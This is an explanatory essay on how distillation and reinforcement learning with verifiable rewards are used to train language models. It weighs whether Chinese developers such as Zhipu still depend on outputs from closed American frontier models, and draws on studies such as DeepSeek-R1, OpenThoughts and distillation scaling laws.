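# Distillation, reinforcement learning and whether AI followers still depend on frontier models

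## The claim that followers no longer need to distill

Distillation is the training of one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. The strongest teachers are mostly closed models. Outsiders can pay to query them but cannot download their weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. American companies run the best closed models. Followers, developers whose best model is behind the best available anywhere, can benefit from training on these models' outputs, and several Chinese followers do so although the terms of service forbid it. Whether they would fall further behind without access depends on what the outputs contribute to a model and what a developer can achieve without them.

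In June 2026 Patrick Toulme, an engineer at Google, gave the clearest statement of the view that followers would manage without distilling frontier models. He was responding to the release of GLM-5.2 by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, which opened the model to subscribers on June 13 and published its weights three days later. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, from the researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, describes it as the only open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and train further) then competing with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on one public ranking of agents. On coding jobs that run for hours, it trailed Anthropic's Opus models by a few percentage points, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*. Such a small gap was hard to explain given the companies'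 budgets. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as Zhipu and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined. The common explanation was copying, but Toulme replied that copying only gets a model started.

The argument depends on reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts at a task. For example, a model learning to repair a fault in a large program makes many attempts. Software runs the program's tests on each one, and training makes the choices in the passing attempts more likely next time. If no attempt ever passes, training has nothing to reinforce, however long it runs. Engineers call this stage the cold start. A developer can get past it by collecting solutions from a stronger model that can already repair such faults, then training its own model to imitate them until, say, one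 attempt in twenty passes. From then on, the follower's model learns from its own successes, passes more often, and begins to solve harder tasks that it used to fail every time. Toulme concluded that further distillation is unnecessary at that point.

Toulme asserted that GLM-5.2 had got this far, but he was an outside engineer interpreting another company's training run. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, treated it as a model distilled from Claude, Anthropic's model family, that generalizes less well than its scores suggest. The two descriptions are compatible, since Toulme's account also starts with distillation, but they lead to different expectations about what comes next.

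Toulme went further, arguing that getting from the level of Claude Opus 4.8, a leading public model that month, to the level of Claude Mythos is easier than reaching Opus 4.8 level from scratch. (Mythos was Anthropic's more capable class of model, which the US government considered too dangerous for general release.) Toulme's reasoning is that the cold start is worst for the weakest models. A model near Opus 4.8 level already succeeds occasionally at a wide range of hard tasks, so nearly every task it practises on yields some signal.

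This works if the gap between the two levels consists of skills that practice can build, but some of it may come from model size. Lambert noted in the Interconnects piece that Claude Fable 5, a model linked with Mythos in the public debate, relied more on scale, and so on the most advanced chips, than the Opus line had. A developer short of chips can't get a larger model by collecting successful attempts. However, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which followed in August, used the same underlying model as GLM-5.2 with much more training on top, and it scored above Fable 5 on some benchmarks, as Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports. Lambert thought it was probably a narrower model than Fable, so the scores do not settle whether practice alone can close the gap.

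*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay posted the day before GLM-5.2 appeared, reaches a similar view by a different argument. It rejects the idea that Chinese progress would stop or slow substantially without access to closed American models. It accepts that frontier outputs are a very good and economical way to get through the cold start, but denies that they are the main source of progress.

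### How developers build a model

Pre-training comes first and usually takes the most text. The model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of writing and code. Midtraining continues this on a smaller, more selective body of text with a higher share of mathematics, code and worked reasoning. These stages produce the base model, which has learned a great deal but does not reliably follow instructions or finish long tasks.

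Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to predict text token by token, as in pre-training, but the text consists of prompts paired with answers they would like the model to give. People once wrote most of these answers, but models now write most of them, and the datasets have grown as a result. According to Lambert's *Lecture 7*, part of a course on post-training, Stanford Alpaca, a well-known dataset from 2023, has 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens. OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens.

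Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does without example answers. The developer supplies a task and an automatic check, such as a known numerical result or a set of software tests. The model writes a complete attempt, called a rollout, and the check returns a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training then adjusts the weights so as to raise the expected reward,

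$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\,[\,r(s,a)\,]$$

where $s$ is the task, $a$ an attempt, $r$ the reward, and $\pi_\theta$ the model with its current weights $\theta$. The subscript on the expectation carries most of Toulme's argument. The attempts come from the model in training, which is what engineers mean by on-policy data; text from any other source is off-policy. Zhipu trained its earlier GLM models with a method that favours attempts scoring above the average of several at the same task, as *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* explains, and when all of them fail, none is above the average.

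So a teacher's worked answers fit naturally into SFT and into midtraining, where they help most according to *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, but they do not fit into RLVR in the same way. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* makes this its main technical point against the copying story. Generating attempts takes most of the computation in reinforcement learning, and another model's attempts cannot replace the model's own. Lambert infers that developers with strong reinforcement learning must be doing most of that work themselves. This is also a problem for followers, because the work that replaces copying requires computing power, which they are short of.

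### What distillation means

"Distillation" also has an older, narrower sense. In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean introduced knowledge distillation, which trains a small model (the student) to match the full range of probabilities that a large one (the teacher) assigns. Suppose that, partway through a sentence, the teacher gives the next token a 60 percent chance of being "rises", a 30 percent chance of being "grows" and a 10 percent chance of being something else. The student is trained on all of these probabilities, so it learns that "grows" was also plausible, which the finished sentence alone would not show.

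For language models, Lambert's lecture writes the quantity that training minimizes as

$$-\sum_{j}\sum_{k} q(k \mid s, u_{<j})\,\log p(k \mid s, u_{<j})$$

Here $u$ is a text that answers prompt $s$, $j$ runs over the positions in it, and $k$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. The teacher's probability for a token is $q$ and the student's is $p$. Computing the inner sum requires the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position.

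Companies that sell access to closed models do not hand that list over. A customer gets the text the model wrote, $\hat{u}$, and can train on that alone:

$$-\sum_{j} \log p(\hat{u}_j \mid s, \hat{u}_{<j})$$

This formula uses a single token at each position instead of a sum over the vocabulary. It is the ordinary SFT formula, with examples written by a model. Given enough of the teacher's answers, it moves the student towards the same probabilities as the first formula does, but the student needs more answers because each one carries less information.

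Politicians and companies mean this second procedure when they speak of Chinese developers distilling Claude or GPT. Anthropic, as quoted in Interconnects, defines distillation as "training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one." Lambert prefers to call it synthetic data, the general term for training data that a model helped generate. The looser sense of distillation is now the common one, and it is the sense relevant to Toulme's claim.

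Meanwhile, companies are again using the technical form of distillation internally. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds distillation throughout the year's leading training recipes, in off-policy, on-policy and self-distilling versions. In the on-policy version, the student writes the text and the teacher's probabilities are used to score each token. This usually requires access to those probabilities and two models that split text into the same tokens. Lambert gives the shared tokens as part of the reason the method thrives within a single company's model family. Self-distillation needs no separate teacher. The coding company Cursor, for instance, built its Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and had a judge check the model's attempts for common bugs. Where the judge found one, it inserted a hint, and the model then learned to produce without the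 hint what it had produced with it.

Toulme says a follower can give up closed foreign models as teachers. A follower that never queried Claude again could still distill from its own larger models, from its own specialist models in mathematics or code, or from open-weight models that others have published.

### Needing a teacher and using one

Toulme's argument is about one use of a stronger model, supplying the first successes. According to Lambert's lecture, models now also write the prompts, label which of two answers is better, and verify answers during reinforcement learning. A follower whose model is well past the cold start might still want a frontier model to grade work that no simple test can check, such as a research report.

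The technology analyst Ben Thompson wrote that distillation now happens during reinforcement learning and is becoming more important to performance. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, answered that Chinese developers do not use the strongest models as teachers at that stage, because they could not afford to and the gain would be modest given how messy grading in reinforcement learning is. He concedes that Anthropic has described DeepSeek and others using Claude in something like a reinforcement learning pipeline, but doubts that this had a substantial effect. If Thompson is right, followers still need a teacher after the cold start, but in a different form. Price is a good argument against using the most expensive model on every attempt, but a weaker one against using a cheaper closed model or using the expensive one on a small share of attempts.

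Chinese organizations are still copying American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents and found that these organizations are using American outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to offset tighter limits on their access to chips. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) carried the findings in November, five months after Toulme's post. The findings show that Chinese developers still consider the outputs worth having, but they leave open how much losing access to them would hurt. They also don't refute Toulme, because developers keep using cheap and convenient things they could do without, and Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute for anyone, including American academics.

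### What would make the gain last

The claim that a follower's gains would last even if it lost all access to frontier models can mean any of three things, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

They may mean that a follower keeps what it has already distilled, which is close to certain. What the student model learned from the teacher's outputs is stored in its weights, on the follower's own machines, so closing the follower's account doesn't remove it. Even Zhipu can't withdraw GLM-5.2, because it released the weights under the MIT license, which lets anyone copy, modify and resell them. The follower also keeps any answers it has saved and can train its next model on them.

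People who say followers no longer need to distill may mean that a follower can keep improving as fast as the leader without doing so. Toulme's steps, if they hold, show that a model past the cold start can improve without a teacher, but not how fast. If a leader gains twelve points a year on some scale of ability and a follower gains eight on its own, the follower keeps improving but falls four points further behind each year. Whether it could match the leader's pace depends on how far reinforcement learning can take a given base model, how much computing power that uses, and who can build enough tasks and graders. Jacques Thibodeau (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", but the company has not yet shown that it can do this.

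The claim may also mean that followers overtake the leaders. The mathematics of distillation doesn't rule this out. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time its flagship, ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of that to good distillation from Opus inside the company. Although a student can pass its teacher, Lambert thinks Chinese models are unlikely to pass the American frontier this way, and says that much depends on release dates. Zhipu probably releases a model within days of finishing it, by Lambert's estimate in Interconnects, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months. A follower can therefore be ahead of every public model and still be well behind the ones the leaders are running internally.

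Few people dispute that followers would keep what they have learned. The disagreement is about whether they could improve as fast as the leader on their own, and whether they could ever overtake it.

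## What a student model gains from a teacher's outputs

A developer distilling from a closed model starts by choosing prompts, the questions and tasks to send to the teacher. This choice largely determines which skills the student learns. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a dataset of worked answers. Each time, they collected 31,600 questions with a teacher's answers, used them to train the same small student (a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family), and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. When they changed only the source of the coding questions, the student's average score ranged from 21.6 to 38.8. Human-written questions did no better as a group than model-generated ones.

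The team then narrowed the pool of questions. For code, a cheap model rated each question's difficulty and the team kept the hardest. For mathematics and science, a cheap model answered each question and the team kept the ones with the longest answers. The teacher then answered every remaining question 16 times. Repeated answers to fewer questions worked about as well as single answers to more questions, which helps developers who are short of good prompts. Lambert thinks finding prompts is now often the hardest part.

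Many developers throw out wrong answers before training. To build the dataset for its reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek sampled several answers to each reasoning question and kept only the correct ones, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Guha and colleagues found no benefit from this step. Their student model averaged 40.0 when a GPT model chose which half of the mathematics answers to keep, and 41.6 when the team chose half at random. Perhaps a solution with a wrong final answer still consists mostly of sound steps.

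*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguishes four uses of closed American models in Chinese training. They can generate synthetic data, including new tasks and scenarios as well as answers. They can supply reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer. They can clean data by removing duplicates and junk from a pre-training corpus or faulty steps from worked solutions. And they can grade another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Cleaning puts none of the teacher's wording into the student, so outsiders would struggle to detect it in a finished model. Training on the teacher's text is easier to spot, and Lambert says this is why some Chinese models call themselves Claude.

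### Why text carries less than probabilities

Once the dataset is ready, the student trains on it by ordinary SFT, in which the target is 100 percent for the token the teacher wrote and zero for every other. Matching probabilities would use the teacher's own percentages as the target. With either method, a training step moves the student's raw score for a token in proportion to the target minus the student's current probability. In the sentence where the teacher gives "rises" 60 percent and "grows" 30 percent, suppose the student gives "grows" only 10 percent. Matching probabilities pushes "grows" up by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 every time. Training on text pushes it up by 0.9 when the teacher wrote "grows", which happens 30 percent of the time, and down by 0.1 otherwise. The average push is 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.7 × 0.1, which is also 0.2, but training on text takes more examples because it reaches that average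 through large pushes that partly cancel.

A customer who receives only text could in principle estimate the teacher's probabilities by repeatedly requesting the next token from the same point. But the mathematics answers in DeepSeek's dataset average about 6,000 tokens, so making a hundred requests at each position would take about 600,000 requests for one answer.

### Why hidden reasoning matters

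Many closed models also return only part of the text they generate. A sample from DeepSeek's dataset, which includes the reasoning trace, shows what is lost. The problem is to find the one whole number $n$ for which a certain minimum sum is also a whole number, and the answer is 12. In the trace, the model works out that the minimum equals $\sqrt{n^4+289}$, tries the two ways of factoring 289, and rejects one of them. The trace also includes doubt about an early result that looks too simple, followed by a recheck of the steps. The solution printed after the trace keeps the main steps but omits the doubt and the rechecking. A student trained only on such solutions gets few examples of how to notice a mistake and recover from it.

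Traces can pass on a teacher's habits of wording. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tracked the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write when they stop to reconsider. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model almost never used the word before DeepSeek trained it on R1's traces, and used it regularly afterwards. Another developer trained the same base model by reinforcement learning without such traces. That version hardly ever wrote "Wait", but scored about as well as DeepSeek's. So the habit can come from the teacher without being the source of the student's ability.

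CNAS says American developers hide reasoning traces partly to prevent copying, but that carefully written prompts can still get models to output them. Lambert considers extracting the traces essential to the copying, because it would be very hard to train a model on answers without reasoning.

A more recent result suggests that a follower may be able to write the missing traces itself. *TraceForge* (2026) used a generator to write reasoning in the style of the student's own model family. The generator was trained only on output from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, whose terms permit this. In two comparisons with the questions and answers held fixed, students trained on these traces scored 3.7 and 7.1 points higher than students trained on the teacher's original traces. The paper also reports essentially the same performance when Qwen3.8-Max writes the final answers too, so that the student never trains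 on a Claude or OpenAI token. If other teams can repeat this, hiding traces will protect closed models less than Lambert's view implies.

### What carried over in 2023 and in 2025

Early attempts at copying closed models transferred mostly style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The students had learned to use lists where ChatGPT did and to sound as authoritative. But on a test of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 20 to 15 percent after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31 percent.

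A narrow dataset worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 factual questions and answers similar to those in the test, and the same model trained on these reached 27 percent. They concluded that imitation can transfer a specific skill with little data, but that matching a stronger model on every kind of task would take an enormous dataset or a better base model.

By January 2025, developers had better base models and much larger datasets. DeepSeek trained several small open-weight models on about 800,000 samples, about 600,000 of which contained worked reasoning. Its table of the data implies a total of about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly thirty times the most that Gudibande and colleagues used. CNAS gives a higher figure of 6.4 billion. DeepSeek applied no reinforcement learning to these students. The table below shows their results on AIME 2024, a competition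 for strong American school students; MATH, a broader set of competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
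| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | not public | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o, then a leading general model, on both mathematics tests but scored far below it on the GPQA science questions, where guessing among four options would score about 25 percent. The smallest student scored 13 points below its teacher on MATH and 38 points below it on GPQA. One plausible reason is that GPQA requires many stored facts as well as a method, and a small model can store fewer facts. That would fit the 2023 finding that imitation adds little knowledge.

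Epoch AI says these students learned from R1's token probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes training them only on text that R1 generated, and Hugging Face reads the paper the same way. So an outsider could in principle train a student on a closed model's text too, though it would need the model's reasoning traces, which DeepSeek had in full for R1.

Newer students soon outperformed R1's. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), published four months later, shows an 8-billion-parameter model matching R1's 32-billion-parameter student on GPQA and beating it by 67.3 to 49.6 percent on AIME 2025. Alibaba trained its small Qwen3 models partly by distillation from its own large ones, using the teacher's probabilities. Datasets containing only a teacher's text also improved. A 7-billion-parameter student that Guha and colleagues trained on their full dataset scored 53 percent on AIME 2025, 15 points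 above R1's student of the same size.

### How much computing power this saves

In April 2026, Epoch AI tried to express such results as a saving in computing power by comparing R1's students with models that reach the same scores through more pre-training. On GPQA the students needed several times less pre-training compute, and on MATH at least hundreds of times less. Epoch AI distrusted the larger figure because a saving that varies so much between tests reflects the tests more than general ability.

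Epoch AI therefore looked for cases in which a distilled model performed well across many benchmarks. One was Olmo 3, an openly documented model from the American nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Epoch AI wrote that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on one-sixth as many tokens, and treated sixfold as an upper limit on the saving. The other was OpenAI's "mini" models, which may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, judging by their speed. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time. From this, Epoch AI guessed that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

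The evidence is weaker than the estimate may suggest. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports only that the model narrows the gap to Alibaba's Qwen 3 with a sixth as many tokens. Because the model is still behind, this doesn't show a sixfold saving at equal quality. OpenAI can train its mini models on the teacher's full probabilities, which a Chinese developer using Claude or GPT can't do. The first case measures tokens and the second measures parameters, and neither translates directly into compute.

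Epoch AI also cautions that very small students lose too much capability, and that distilled models may do well on familiar benchmarks but worse elsewhere. It adds that the leaders could keep their best models private, and that even a good student would need large-scale reinforcement learning to handle a wide range of environments.

CNAS explains why nobody has directly measured how much Chinese models gain from copied data. A clean test would train the same model twice, with and without that data. This would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Comparing finished models doesn't help much either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in coding and science, where copying may be easiest, but a company short of money would choose to work on those skills anyway.

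If the estimate is roughly right, a three- to fivefold saving would reduce a tenfold shortage of compute to a two- or threefold one. This assumes the saving applies to all of a developer's compute, including experiments, on which Zhipu and MiniMax spend much more than on final training runs, according to Epoch AI.

### Why a better teacher can produce a worse student

One might expect followers to learn most from the strongest model they can reach. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested this for pre-training, with teachers and students ranging from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They measured each model by its loss on ordinary text, where a lower loss means better prediction, and fitted this formula:

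$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{\,c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\,d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

$L_S$ is the student's loss and $L_T$ the teacher's. $N_S$ is the student's size, $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on, and $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss it would reach on the same amount of text without a teacher. The remaining letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments. The term after the plus sign measures the student's error in imitating the teacher. It shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text, and grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher's predictions are harder to reproduce. Improving a weak teacher therefore helps the student only up to a point. Beyond it, the imitation error grows by more than the teacher's loss falls, and the student gets worse, an effect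 researchers call the capacity gap.

According to the formula, if a developer has to train both models, training the student directly always beats training a teacher first and then distilling from it. When the teacher already exists, distillation works better up to a certain compute budget, which rises with the student's size, and ordinary training catches up beyond it. Distillation therefore most favours a follower that is short of compute and has access to a model someone else has trained. But Busbridge and colleagues trained students to match a teacher's probabilities on web text, using models far smaller than today's leaders, so their work supports the direction of the effect but doesn't measure how much a follower would gain from copying Claude.

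Researchers have found something similar when they train students on reasoning traces. Guha and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with QwQ-32B, a much smaller reasoning model from Alibaba. R1 was the stronger model, scoring 23 points higher on one science and mathematics test, but the student averaged 44.2 when QwQ answered the mathematics questions used for training and 41.6 when R1 did. *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025) had three teachers answer the same 1.89 million questions and kept only verified answers. Students trained on AM-Thinking-v1's answers did better than those trained on answers from R1 or Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. AM-Thinking-v1's answers were also easier for a language model to predict and more varied in length.

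Predictability is part of the explanation, because a student learns more easily from reasoning close to its own. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired many teachers with many students and found that teachers from a distant model family, such as OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, often produced worse results. A very small teacher could also fail to help a larger student, so choosing a weak teacher does not solve the problem.

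The length of a teacher's reasoning also affects how much its student learns. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two teachers with almost identical accuracy, one of which had learned to keep its reasoning short. That teacher's student scored 56.9 percent, while the other teacher's student scored 59.0 percent. The shorter reasoning probably skipped steps that the student still needed. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes that developers check for this before training by showing the student part of a correct solution and counting how often it can finish it.

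The teacher's strength still matters. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that the benefits of a stronger teacher can outweigh the capacity gap, and recommends the stronger teacher when the difference between teachers is large and distillation helps at all. Much of the stronger teacher's advantage came from supplying more training data. That suggests a frontier model is most useful on tasks that other teachers rarely solve, and may be a poor choice on tasks that a cheaper model already solves reliably. Lambert similarly argues that in research-level physics, where American models are far ahead, a first set of their solutions would be valuable to a follower. For familiar mathematics and code, he notes that the teams with the best public datasets have struggled to replace small, older teachers with the strongest models.

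### When a student passes its teacher

The teacher's ability is not a strict ceiling on the student's, though Gudibande and colleagues expected it to be a rough one. In some of Busbridge and colleagues' runs, the student finished with a lower loss than its teacher. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) also found that weaker teachers can improve stronger students in pre-training. This helps leaders too, because the best teacher available for a new frontier model is often a model from the previous generation.

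On reasoning tasks, a developer can train a student to outperform its teacher by selecting from the teacher's answers. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt on average, but 90 percent when it had 64 attempts at each. A developer who samples many answers to such problems and keeps the correct ones will therefore have solutions to problems that the teacher usually gets wrong. A student that learned them all would be more reliable than its teacher. This requires a way to check the answers, and the benefit isn't automatic, since filtering failed in the OpenThoughts experiments.

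Olmo 3's developers found another way to use a teacher's outputs after imitation stopped working. They had already trained the model on traces from QwQ-32B and R1, and training it further on answers from Qwen3 32B made it worse. So they paired each of those answers with one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, and trained Olmo 3 to prefer the better answer. This raised its score on AIME 2025 from 66.2 to 70.7 percent, about level with Qwen3 32B itself. The gain came from the difference in quality between the paired answers, so the better one didn't have to be good enough to imitate.

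Reinforcement learning then raised the score of a later version, Olmo 3.1, to 78.1 percent on the same test, compared with 70.9 percent for Qwen3 32B. On GPQA, Olmo 3.1 remained more than ten points behind Qwen3 32B. Its performance was still improving when its developers ran out of compute and stopped training.

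## How reinforcement learning gets its first successes

DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares a model's attempts at a task with one another. The model writes a group of $G$ attempts, an automatic check scores each one, and the software converts each score $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

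The numerator is how far the attempt scored above or below the group's average. Dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary, puts easy and hard tasks on a common scale. GRPO reinforces a success most strongly when it is rare. In a group of 16, the size DeepSeek used, if one attempt passes and 15 fail, the passing attempt gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure gets about −0.26. If eight pass, each pass gets +1 and each failure gets −1.

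Training then adjusts the weights to increase the following quantity, which *DeepSeek-R1* averages over many tasks:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{KL}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the attempt's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. Raising $\rho_i$ for an attempt with a positive advantage makes similar attempts more likely. The clip removes the benefit of moving $\rho_i$ too far at once. The last term pulls the model back towards a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

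If all 16 attempts fail, or all 16 pass, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero. Only the pull towards the reference copy remains, and it contains no information about the task.

### How the success rate sets the cost

Suppose each attempt passes with probability $p$, independently of the others. A group is useful if it contains at least one pass and at least one failure, and the chance of that is

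$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

where $(1-p)^G$ is the chance that every attempt fails and $p^G$ the chance that every attempt passes. For groups of 16, the formula gives these results:

| Success rate | Useful groups | Attempts per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | no number is enough |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | about 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 108 |
| 0.05 | 56% | 29 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 20 |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 16 |
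| 0.99 | 15% | 108 |

A small set of distilled solutions that raises the success rate from 0.001 to 0.1 therefore makes useful groups about 50 times more common. The model still fails nine attempts in ten, but reinforcement learning can now improve it with a reasonable amount of compute.

Larger groups don't solve the problem. When $p$ is small, a group of 128 is almost eight times as likely to contain a success as a group of 16, but it also takes eight times as much computation, so the developer still needs roughly $1/p$ attempts per success. A language model gives every possible text some tiny probability, which means $p$ is never exactly zero. But a success rate of one in a billion is zero for any practical computing budget, so how severe the cold start is depends partly on how much computing power the developer has.

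In practice, developers may want a success rate well above zero. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning model built without an outside teacher, describes a strict filter. The model first makes 16 attempts at each problem, and the software drops the problem if none passes or more than 12 do. For the remaining problems, it extends the group to 128 attempts and keeps a problem only if between 10 and 80 percent pass. A problem that the model solves one time in twenty would nearly always fail this test, although the formula counts most of its groups as useful. Microsoft filters this way because groups with almost identical scores contain little signal. It had more than five million problems to draw on, so it could discard many of them.

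Some successes are also less useful for training than others. DeepSeek's training set included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each. A model that guesses at random passes 12.5 to 25 percent of the time, so at least 88 percent of groups would be useful by the formula, but training would reinforce whatever reasoning preceded a lucky guess. Microsoft rewrote most of its multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones for this reason.

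### Starting with no examples

DeepSeek tested whether a model needs example traces. It took V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only been pre-trained, and applied GRPO without SFT. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning between two markers and then give an answer. The software rewarded correct answers and use of the required format. Training ran for 10,400 steps, and in each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. DeepSeek called the resulting model R1-Zero.

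R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, close to the finished R1's 79.8. On GPQA Diamond it scored 75.8 percent, above R1's 71.5. Its answers grew much longer during training, as it began to check its work and try alternatives without being shown any examples.

But R1-Zero was a poor product. Its output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning. It followed 46.6 percent of prompts correctly on a test of precise instructions, compared with 83.3 percent for R1. It scored 12.2 percent on Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing test, while DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, built on the same base, scored 49.6 percent.

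R1-Zero is good evidence that a model can learn to reason at length without a teacher's traces. It is weaker evidence about the cold start, because a model that already solves 15.6 percent of competition problems is mostly past it. At that success rate, 93 percent of groups would be useful. The average includes problems that the model never solved, but the others provided plenty of useful groups for training.

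DeepSeek had earlier tried reinforcement learning on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers got longer, the models began to repeat themselves. DeepSeek concluded that the method needs a large enough base model. However, it later succeeded with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model specialized in mathematics, which reached 22.3 percent on AIME 2024 through reinforcement learning alone, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. So a base model's earlier training in the subject seems to matter as well as its size.

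For a small model, learning from a teacher still gave much better results for the effort than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0 percent on AIME 2024, while the same base model distilled from R1 scored 72.6 percent. Part of that difference may come from DeepSeek's training recipe, since another developer's reinforcement learning on this base model did about as well as distillation.

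### Other ways to find a first success

The simplest alternative to a teacher is to sample the follower's own model many times, keep the attempts that pass, and train on them by SFT. This raises the success rate, and the developer can repeat the process. But it takes many attempts when the success rate is low. At a rate of 0.001, collecting 100 solutions takes about 100,000 attempts, or 600 million tokens if each attempt is 6,000 tokens long, like the average mathematics answer in DeepSeek's dataset. A teacher that passes half the time would produce 100 solutions in about 200 attempts.

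Getting the first successes takes less compute than it appears to, because developers can save each successful solution and reuse it in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as often as they like. GRPO, by contrast, needs fresh attempts, and Microsoft AI discards any that come from weights more than 40 updates old.

DeepSeek used R1-Zero this way to start R1. It collected several of the model's attempts at each of a few thousand problems and kept those with correct answers and readable reasoning. People rewrote some of them in a conversational style, and a DeepSeek chat model rewrote more in the same style. DeepSeek calls the result "cold-start data", but its main purpose was to make R1's output pleasant to read. Training on it lowered the AIME score from R1-Zero's 77.9 percent to 59.0 percent, and later training recovered the loss.

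A developer can also begin with easier tasks, in the hope that practice on them raises the success rate on harder ones. Microsoft's filter has this effect without a fixed timetable. As the model improves, the filter drops problems that the model now solves in more than 80 percent of attempts and adds harder ones that it now solves in more than 10 percent. Microsoft also limited attempts to about 8,000 tokens at first and doubled the limit in stages to 128,000. A weak model rarely benefits from long reasoning, so the lower limit reduced the compute used on its many failures.

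Partial hints help when a developer has a correct solution but the model can't reproduce it. If a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole proof about once in 1,000 attempts. When the prompt supplies the first seven steps, the model has three left and succeeds 12.5 percent of the time, which is enough for reinforcement learning. If training raises its reliability on those last three steps to 90 percent each, the developer can then supply only the first four steps, and the model will finish about 9 percent of the time. Real proofs don't divide so neatly, and a model may learn to continue good solutions without learning to begin one. A person can write the correct solution that the method requires.

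Microsoft's base model trained on trillions of tokens of code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share software. For much of this text, the model learned to predict the change a programmer made from the files as they were before it. This is close to repairing a fault, so the model had already trained on a vast number of human demonstrations before reinforcement learning began.

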